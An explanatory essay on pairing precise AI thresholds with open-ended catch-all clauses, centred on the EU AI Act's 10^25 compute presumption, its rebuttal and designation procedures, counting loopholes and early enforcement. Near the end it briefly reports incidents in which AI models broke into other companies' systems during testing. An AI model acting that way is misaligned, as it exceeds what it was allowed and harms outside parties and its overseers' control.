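# Combining precise AI thresholds with judgment-based catch-all clauses

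## Why drafters combine precise thresholds with open-ended clauses

Laws and company policies on advanced AI have to specify which models get stricter treatment, and many use a threshold to do so. Some thresholds are numbers. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds 10^25. Other thresholds describe a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Developers set these capability thresholds for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published documents stating which abilities they watch for and what they will do when a model reaches them.

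Drafters often pair a precise threshold with a catch-all clause, an open-ended provision for cases the threshold does not settle well. An extending clause brings in cases the threshold misses. For example, it may let a regulator apply the stricter duties to a particular model that falls below the threshold, a decision lawyers call a designation. A releasing clause exempts cases the threshold catches, typically after the developer has shown that its model is less dangerous than one would expect from the threshold.

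Tax law and financial regulation combined precise thresholds with open-ended clauses long before anyone regulated AI, and most of the theory about the combination comes from those fields. One recurring worry is that a company that faces only a number can arrange its affairs to stay just under it. The opposite worry is that whoever applies an open-ended clause can use it to bring back the judgment that the number was meant to exclude.

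### Rules, standards and what each costs

A bright-line rule, such as "do not drive faster than 90 kilometres an hour", is a requirement triggered by a fact that anyone can check without judgment. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", states a general aim or quality, and somebody has to judge in each case whether the conduct meets it. Real provisions lie along a range between the two. Writers on regulation also speak of principles, meaning very general standards such as "AI systems should be safe".

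The usual economic account of the choice comes from Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School, whose *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Drafters decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires when applying it to something already done. Rules therefore typically take more work to create, since drafters must settle beforehand what the law should demand. Standards take more work to use, because people deciding how to act and adjudicators judging them later must each redo some of that work.

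Whether a rule or a standard costs less therefore depends heavily on how often people use the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $5 million to write and $10,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $210,000 each time. The rule costs $4 million more to write but saves $200,000 per use, so the two cost the same after 20 uses. After 100 uses, the rule has cost $6 million and the standard $22 million. If people use the law only five times, the standard is cheaper. A "use" includes every time a company consults the law to plan its work, not just the few times that end in a dispute.

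Kaplow's analysis gives reasons for both standards and rules in frontier AI. Few companies train the most capable models, which favours standards. But rules have an advantage in guiding behaviour, because people are more likely to comply with a requirement they can easily look up before acting than with one that is defined only afterwards. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, but cannot know in advance whether a court will call its precautions reasonable.

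Kaplow's article distinguishes how complex a law is from when its content is decided. People often compare a simple rule with a complex standard and blame the rule's mistakes on its being a rule rather than on its simplicity. Drafters could write an elaborate rule, with separate thresholds for compute, users and scores on a biology test. It would produce fewer mistakes than a single number, but it would take a lot of work to write and read. A catch-all clause is the other way to refine a crude rule. It keeps the number simple and leaves someone to work out the hard cases if they arise. The tax scholar David Weisbach has made a related case for anti-avoidance doctrines.

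In the figures above, a rule applied 100 times, with five cases needing individual judgment at $210,000 each, costs about $7 million plus the cost of drafting the clause, compared with $22 million for the pure standard. The saving depends on people knowing roughly which five cases will need judgment. If every developer near the line has to work out whether the clause applies, all of them will pay for that judgment, and the combination loses much of its advantage.

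### How a threshold goes wrong

A threshold is a stand-in for something harder to observe. Training compute only partly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only partly indicates the harm it might cause. A rule based on a threshold will therefore catch some cases that don't raise the concern behind it and miss some that do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to state the desired outcome clearly, let it guide the choice of threshold, and provide ways to update both the value and the metric as technology changes.

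Such updating corrects fixed errors, but it helps less when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. One such response is creative compliance, which the legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan analysed in 1991. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes it as working out how to avoid a rule in substance while complying with its form. The conduct is lawful, so ordinary enforcement does not reach it. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, pointed out that even when a tax office aims only to secure compliance, taxpayers can use compliance to frustrate the policy.

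*Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, observes that a change of conduct that escapes a prohibition is sometimes simply deterrence. A developer that builds a weaker and safer model to stay below a compute threshold has done what the legislature hoped. Building a model below the threshold that is as dangerous as one above it would be creative compliance, but the compute figure may be the same in both cases.

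The same article finds serious defects in three common responses to evasion. A legislature can tolerate it, which is a mistake if much of the activity worth regulating takes place near the edge of the rule, or moves there. It can issue one narrow rule after another, which is expensive and may still leave the law lagging behind evasion. Or it can use a broad standard, which inevitably covers too much and leaves room for other abuses. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, adds that schemes to get around simple commands may make complex law unavoidable. Drafters who combine a threshold with a catch-all clause are trying to avoid the defects of these three responses by using elements of both the narrow rule and the broad standard, but the result may have the defects of both.

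### One hundred models

An invented example shows which errors each type of clause can correct. Developers release 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous in the sense the legislature means. Testing all 100 thoroughly would cost too much, so the law sets a compute threshold. The threshold covers 12 models, 8 of them dangerous. The law therefore imposes unnecessary duties for four harmless models and misses two dangerous ones.

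Then two developers, each with a dangerous model above the threshold, rearrange their training so that the official count comes out just below it. This breaks no rule, and their models keep the same abilities. The threshold now covers 10 models, 6 of them dangerous, and misses 4 other dangerous models. The share of dangerous models it covers has dropped from 80 to 60 percent.

| Situation | Dangerous, covered | Harmless, covered | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, left alone |
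|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 8 | 4 | 2 | 86 |
| After the two redesigns | 6 | 4 | 4 | 86 |
| With a perfect extending clause | 10 | 4 | 0 | 86 |
| With a perfect releasing clause | 6 | 0 | 4 | 90 |
| With both, perfectly applied | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The extending clause covers dangerous models that the threshold misses, including those redesigned to evade it. A releasing clause exempts the four harmless models that the threshold catches, but does not cover the redesigned ones. It may slightly reduce evasion, since the developer of a harmless model can ask for release instead of redesigning it, but developers of dangerous models could not honestly ask for release.

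An authority will make mistakes with either clause, but designating models below the threshold is harder than releasing models above it. To find the 4 dangerous models below the threshold, the authority has to search among 90, and no developer there has any reason to volunteer. Even if it recognises all 4, wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless models would add about 4 more, so roughly half of its designations would be mistakes. Only 10 models are candidates for release, and developers who want release will come forward with evidence. However, mistakenly releasing a dangerous model removes it from the law's coverage entirely.

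The results get worse if the person applying the clause has an interest in the outcome. If developers decide whether to release their own models from the duties, all ten would prefer to be released. If the developers of 3 of the 6 dangerous models that the law covers persuade themselves that their models are safe, the law covers only 3 dangerous models and misses 7. The bare threshold did better than that even after the redesigns. If developers decide whether to extend the duties to models below the threshold, they gain little by adding duties for themselves. The 4 missed models will probably stay missed, while outsiders who read the clause believe that somebody is protecting them.

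Public authorities have interests too. An agency that wants a wider remit, or a government annoyed with a particular firm, could designate harmless models from among the 86. An agency that wants to protect a national champion could leave the clause unused. Black notes that in financial supervision, general principles give regulators flexibility and can save them from their own lack of foresight, but regulators often settle into conservative readings, particularly where there is little political support for tough enforcement. In the example, coverage stays where the threshold put it if nobody uses an extending clause, but shrinks if a releasing clause is abused, which is a reason to be stricter about who may hold a releasing clause.

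### Can a vague principle make the law more certain?

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that rules give more certainty where the matter is simple and stable, but that rules backed by binding principles can give more certainty than rules alone where it is complex and changing. Most lawyers, by contrast, would expect any open-ended clause to reduce certainty. In a complicated field, each detailed rule leaves gaps. Well-advised parties find them, and the legislature fills them with further rules, which create new boundaries and contradictions. After some years the text is very precise at every point, but nobody can predict confidently how it will treat a novel arrangement. A reader who knows the law's purpose, and knows that decisions will follow it, has a better chance of predicting the outcome.

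Braithwaite sets out a design for tax law in *Making Tax Law More Certain* (2003). The legislature first defines overarching principles that bind taxpayers, including a general principle against avoidance. It then writes rules for the complex area and provides that the principles prevail wherever the two conflict. Judges therefore use the rules to help them apply the law's purpose, which reverses the familiar practice of consulting the purpose to interpret the rules. For the most common transactions, the legislature adds perhaps a dozen sets of specific rules that are in effect worked examples, each with an explanation that it takes this form to honour the principles. The plan also has to deal with judges who revert to putting rules first, and it relies on judges, practitioners and the wider community coming to share a sense of what the principles require.

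A threshold with a catch-all clause usually gives purpose less power over the rule than Braithwaite's design, in which the rule was never final. The threshold binds until someone successfully invokes the clause. Both approaches still rest on the claim that a rule's purpose should be able to override its wording when the two conflict. Black similarly defends a tiered approach, in which principles need detailed rules beneath them in some areas, and detailed rules need principles to stop people from exploiting their gaps.

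The objection to adding an open-ended clause is about who holds power. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, finds the usual arguments from certainty and predictability frequently overstated and treats rules mainly as ways to allocate power. On this view, a legislature that writes a number keeps the decision, while one that writes "severe risk" passes it to whoever interprets "severe". If a principle can override the number, its interpreter regains the discretion that the number had removed. A developer who stayed under the threshold in good faith may then learn after the fact that this was not enough. Black reports that critics of principles-based regulation make this complaint, saying it lets regulators act retrospectively. Vagueness can also benefit the regulated side. Black cites the association of US state insurance regulators, which blamed the American savings and loan crisis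 on a move to principles and argued that the ambiguities of principles may work against consumers in court. That opinion, given in response to a government consultation, doesn't prove the cause, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

How much power the interpreter regains depends on how easily the threshold can be displaced. Schauer describes the legal systems most familiar to his readers as ones in which a limited set of rules has presumptive but not conclusive force. A threshold with a releasing or extending clause has the same structure on a smaller scale. If only unusually strong reasons can displace the threshold, the interpreter gains a little power over odd cases, but if any good reason is enough, the threshold does little to constrain the interpreter.

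A bare rule may also not remove discretion. In the invented example, the two developers who redesigned were the ones who chose which dangerous models the law would cover. A precise rule with no open-ended clause behind it passes part of the decision to parties with good engineers and good lawyers. The disagreement between Braithwaite and his critics is then less about whether to have discretion than about who may be trusted with it, and under what checks. Black's conclusion also concerns trust. She writes about the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's main financial regulator, after the credit crisis had damaged the reputation of its principles-based approach. She concludes that such regulation needs some trust between regulator and firms before it can help to build more. Without that trust, firms that cannot tell what enforcers will accept may become very cautious and lose the flexibility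 that principles were supposed to give them.

### A proposal to start with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known application of these ideas to AI, recommends that policymakers begin by requiring frontier developers to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, along with some rules. It also recommends that regulators and third parties closely oversee compliance, and that governments urgently build up regulatory capacity. It adds that the regime should probably become more rule-based over time.

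They reached this by asking how specific a requirement could be, and who should specify it, for each of nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security controls and vulnerability reporting. A specific rule is easier to enforce and gives developers more certainty, but it can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts better and suits a regulator that does not yet know what conduct would best serve its aim.

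Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their recommendation. They assume that risks from frontier systems are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer an approach that relies more on rules.

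The proposal needs close oversight because its assumptions about developers are in tension: it would let companies work out what "safe" requires while assuming that their interests are not fully aligned with safety. It also dates from mid-2024, when the EU had only just adopted the AI Act and there was almost no record of AI regulators applying either principles or rules to frontier models. Its main lesson for catch-all clauses is that, if rules are supposed to grow out of experience with principles, regulators need to record their reasons each time they use such a clause so that later drafters can turn those decisions into rules.

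### What to ask of a catch-all clause

Two clauses with nearly the same wording can work very differently. The arguments above suggest checking first who may invoke the clause, because a public authority, the developer and a court have different information and interests, as in the example of the hundred models. They also suggest checking whether the clause extends the rule to more models or releases models from it, because the two kinds go wrong in different ways and different people are tempted to misuse them.

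The burden of proof decides doubtful cases, which are common in AI. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from a fact, such as crossing a threshold, unless the affected party proves otherwise. Suppose 10 models are above the threshold and the tests on 5 of them are inconclusive. Those 5 stay under the duties if developers have to prove that their models are harmless, but are exempt if the authority has to prove danger.

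Publishing the reasons for each decision under the clause also matters. Without them, outsiders cannot tell a justified exception from a favour, other developers cannot learn how the clause will affect them, and drafters have no record of past decisions to help them write a better threshold.

Finally, the decision may or may not be open to review. A reviewer can correct a decision-maker who has a stake in the outcome, and can also lead the regulator to make the clause more precise. In the British case, appeals against Financial Services Authority decisions went to a specialist tribunal. Black saw early signs that the tribunal might demand considerable precision from the regulator about what conduct it required, even where no detailed provision existed. A regulator facing that demand will start to write down in advance what its open-ended clause means, and some of what it writes will be new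 bright-line rules.

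## The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act combines a single numerical threshold with both kinds of catch-all clause. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can ask for release from the Act's stricter duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose those duties on models below the threshold. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and only the Commission enforces them, through its AI Office.

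Those rules have two tiers. The lower tier applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a model (or has one developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models are in the upper tier.

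### The legal test behind the number

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two ways, neither with a numerical threshold, for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

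The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A systemic risk comes specifically from such capabilities, can spread at scale to the products built on a model, and significantly affects the EU market. This effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The threshold appears only in the article's second paragraph, as a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. High compute suggests high capability, which in turn suggests systemic risk, and a provider can try to rebut either inference.

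Read literally, the first route also covers a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations if it performs as well as the best models in the world. Such a model would belong in the upper tier without any Commission decision, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. The Commission does not currently apply the Act this way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give only two triggers for notification, which are crossing the threshold and modifying another company's upper-tier model with a large amount of further compute. In its published answers to frequent questions, the Commission also tells providers of models below 10^25 operations that it does not expect them to notify it or carry out the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

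Developers therefore get the certainty of a bright-line rule where the legislature wrote a standard. That certainty is incomplete because the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also add capability benchmarks to the trigger.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that lets it amend technical parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Article 51 obliges the Commission to use this power when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets the leading developers train with many more operations, so a fixed threshold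 covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. In answers it published earlier, the Commission said it aimed to keep identifying the most advanced models and might change the value or introduce additional thresholds. On 27 July 2026, the number in Article 51 was still 10^25.

### Counting to 10^25

For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token and need a different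 formula.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Meta's technical report. Its training compute by this formula is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same figure as an estimate by RTR, an Austrian regulator. By the same formula, the model passed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training.

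For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24, which is 63 percent of the threshold. The developer could train it on almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold. The presumption does not apply to this model, however capable it is. It can enter the upper tier only if it is found to have high-impact capabilities or is designated, and under the Commission's current practice that means designation.

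A provider may instead calculate the total from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak. They pass the threshold after 29 days and perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations over the full run. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a provider cannot lower its total by training with less precise numbers.

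Providers may choose any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10.4 × 10^24, a range that crosses the threshold. Even with this bright-line rule, the provider's judgement decides whether the Commission is told about a model near the threshold. The guidelines ask providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which at least lets the AI Office check them afterwards.

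### Compute as a first filter

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. It uses compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, describes the compute threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks for capability.

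Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend that limited role in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But the correlation with risk is loose, so they oppose using compute alone to determine what safeguards a model needs. They argue that a threshold should trigger notification and closer examination, and that the results of that examination should inform the choice of safeguards.

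Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung address the later stage in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommend that companies first define how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions, because risk estimates are still unreliable. Combining the two papers' approaches would mean using compute to select which models to examine and mainly capability to decide what happens to them.

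The Act comes close to this but goes further, because crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold brings all the upper-tier duties at once, before anyone at the Commission has examined the model. Much of the work those duties require is examining the model, and under the guidelines measures should be proportionate to the risk, so a provider whose model proves fairly harmless should have less to do. The provider must still do the assessment unless it obtains release.

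### Notice and rebuttal

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Providers often know in advance because large training runs take months to plan. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, because later training also counts toward the total.

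The releasing clause lets a provider submit, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The European Commission places the burden of producing evidence on the provider. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the upper tier.

A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it, perhaps because the training was inefficient. The Commission wants benchmark results as evidence, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details of the architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. It then asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. A provider that only raises a reasonable doubt would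 probably fail. The Commission introduced the word "manifestly" in its guidelines, and the EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same expression in its rules on large online platforms. Because the word does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider that lost on this point could argue in court that the Commission had demanded more than the Act does.

A provider's other option is to accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The guidelines make this difficult, because they exclude arguments based on safeguards that the provider has installed or plans to install. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep assessing and reducing. Exempting a provider from the upper-tier duties because of its safeguards would also end its legal duty to maintain those safeguards. Providers can instead use safeguards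 to show that they are meeting the upper-tier duties.

Asking to be freed from those duties does not suspend them. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so if a request did suspend them, a provider with a hopeless case could file one, release its model and avoid the duties for months. The rule disadvantages providers with good cases, who have to comply until the Commission informs them that their request has succeeded.

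Before rejecting a request, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. It must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the request. After a release, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the decision was based on misleading or seriously incomplete information, and the Commission may then reverse the decision. It can also designate the same model later.

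### "Most advanced" is a moving level

If a provider argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the Commission looks at whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The guidelines say that the level of capability required "is expected to change over time". The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

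In a hypothetical example, the best models score 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge in the first year, and a new model that also scores 60 clearly has high-impact capabilities. Two years later, the best models score 95, and another company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations that scores 60. The company can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, although it could help an attacker as much as the earlier model could.

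A moving threshold is reasonable because the newest models bring the least familiar risks, defences against older models may have improved, and an ever-growing upper tier would strain the AI Office's capacity. This reasoning is weaker for a danger that depends on an absolute level of ability, such as competent help with a weapon. The extending clause does not obviously cover such dangers, since designation requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to the same moving level. To designate an older kind of model, the Commission would probably have to rely on its impact, for example because very many people use it.

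### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model under two powers. The first enforces the existing rule when a provider should have notified the Commission of its model and did not. The duties count from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify. The second, the extending clause, lets the Commission designate a model for equivalent capabilities or impact even though its provider has broken no rule. The duties then begin only when the Commission informs the provider, so a developer that stayed below the threshold in good faith may get new duties but not a penalty for having failed to perform them earlier. This answers part of the complaint about retrospective regulation that Black reports.

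The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Article 90 lets the panel send a reasoned alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52 refers only to the first of these grounds. The mismatch probably matters little in practice, because the Commission can always act without an alert.

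The Commission must make this decision using Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria in the Act as adopted. The first three concern how the provider made the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use. The fourth covers the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences. The fifth covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how readily the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The last two concern the model's reach, meaning its impact on the EU market and its number of registered end users.

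Under the criterion on market impact, the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market, due to its reach, once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of them, so it does not by itself put the model in the upper tier. This matters because 10,000 businesses is a modest customer base for a popular model, and an automatic rule at that level would cover many ordinary products. The figure can also miss models with a wide reach. If anyone can download a model's weights (its trained parameters) and run it privately, it may have few registered users of any kind.

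The annex assigns no weights to its criteria. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation would look unremarkable on size and compute, so the Commission would have to base a designation on test results, autonomy or reach. The Commission has indicated that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which is relevant to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Providers can learn from the annex what the Commission will consider, but they cannot calculate whether it will designate their model.

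After designation, the burden shifts to the provider, which can request reassessment after six months at the earliest and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong can't use this procedure to challenge it and would have to go to the EU courts.

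| Step | Who starts it | Who must show what | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 | Provider, by notifying | The compute figure is enough | Begin when the model meets the condition |
| Rebuttal | Provider, with its notification | Provider: no high-impact capabilities, or no systemic risk | Continue during review; end when the provider learns of acceptance |
| Designation for equivalence | Commission, with or without an alert | Commission: equivalent capabilities or impact | Begin when the provider learns of the decision |
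| Reassessment | Provider, after six months or more | Provider: new reasons since the decision | Continue unless the Commission ends the designation |

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not require the Commission to publish its reasons for accepting a rebuttal or designating a model. The provider concerned receives those reasons, but other developers may learn only whether a model is on the list.

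### The lower threshold at 10^23

These rules apply only to general-purpose models, a category that also combines a judgment-based definition with a number. Under the Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission's guidelines add an indicative test, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. It had first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after a public consultation because several smaller models in its original sample were research projects by universities and non-profits.

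In exceptional cases, a model above the threshold is excluded from the category because it lacks generality, or one below the threshold is included because it has enough. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. It meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model because it can do only one kind of task.

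Providers can decide for themselves whether their models qualify for the exception at the lower threshold, without the application and formal decision required at 10^25, though the AI Office may disagree later. This is tolerable where the stakes are documentation and copyright, and formal decisions for every small model would be expensive. But the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission's power to designate models also apply only to general-purpose models. A system trained with 10^26 operations solely to design proteins could be dangerous, yet if it lacks generality, the presumption does not cover it and the Commission cannot designate it.

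### Ways around the count

The compute threshold leaves room for creative compliance wherever developers can add capability without adding operations that count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, discusses four techniques that can save training compute while preserving or increasing a model's abilities: fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and spending more compute when the model answers questions. All four have ordinary engineering uses, so a developer that adopts one may not be trying to avoid the law. The paper recommends policy changes to address the loopholes. In general, drafters can count more of the work that went into a model or add a trigger that does not depend on training compute.

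Under the EU's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute used to produce those weights counts too, which covers many cases where models are reused or expanded. Everything a provider does to a model after its main training run is treated as part of the same model, so the provider cannot restart the count by releasing an improved version under a new name.

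The main gap is distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student's compute count excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute the teacher uses to generate training text, even text the developer discards, unless the text is publicly accessible. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter student described above. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds about 4 × 10^24 operations to the student's 6.3 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer makes the generated text public, the official count falls back to 6.3 × 10^24, even though the student is the same.

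The Commission's reason for this exemption is that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. A later developer who collects text from the internet cannot know how much computing went into generating it. This reason hardly applies to the company that generated the text.

The threshold can also miss a model that a second company modifies. The Commission normally treats the second company as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company modifies it with another 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the first company is below the threshold and the second is below the one-third limit. That limit is only indicative, however. The underlying standard is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities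 or systemic risk, so the Commission could still decide that the second company is a provider.

The compliance dates create a similar incentive. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission treats later versions from the same main training run as the same model. This prevents providers from restarting the compute count, but the Commission accepts that it may also extend the transitional period to versions released after the 2025 date. A company could therefore postpone its duties by continuing to improve an older base model, although it would forgo any gains from a new training run.

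Compute spent on answering questions does not count as training compute. Changing the definition to include it would not easily solve the problem, because the amount depends on how customers use the model and nobody knows it when training begins. Designation suits this case better, since the Commission can test what the model does when the model has plenty of time to work.

The extending clause can restore coverage of a model redesigned to avoid the threshold, but it does little to deter the redesign. A company that deliberately trains with 9.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations to stay below the threshold pays no fine for doing so if it is found out. It only takes on the duties it would have had anyway, at a later date. Staying just below the threshold therefore remains worthwhile unless designation is quick and likely.

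### The record so far

The Commission has been able to designate models and decide on rebuttals since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. During the first year, it could place a model in the systemic-risk category but could not punish the provider for ignoring the resulting duties.

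By autumn 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires, or to have confirmed any designation below the threshold. An accepted rebuttal would be harder for outsiders to notice, because the Commission has no duty to publish it. It is unclear from the public record whether designations are lacking because no model below 10^25 has yet warranted one, or because the AI Office has lacked the staff and evidence to find a model that does.

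The means of finding such models are recent. The scientific panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, which also reported new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. These bodies have to watch the whole market for general-purpose models, and providers of models below the 10^25 threshold do not file notifications. The AI Office can demand technical documentation from many of these providers, but providers of qualifying open-source models below the upper tier do not have to draw it up, so for those models the office would depend more on testing the published weights.

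The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while an article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since it was a Monday and 29 August was a Saturday, and Mätzler writes as a representative of providers who dealt with the office directly.

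According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring, while the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 to questions about safety and security, and adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients. It also notes that a request does not establish an infringement. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but the headline of AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

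Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their upper-tier duties. The office must therefore have a working view of which providers belong in that tier, even without a public list. These providers can infer from their letters how the office classifies them, but their customers and competitors cannot.

None of this has yet tested the extending clause. The requests followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during testing. Both are leading developers whose models very probably exceed the 10^25 threshold anyway. Civil-society groups have also urged the Commission to concentrate on such companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter on enforcement, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*,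 that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible advice for a small office with new powers, but following it means postponing the search for models below the threshold that pose systemic risk.

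## The EU Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper presumption

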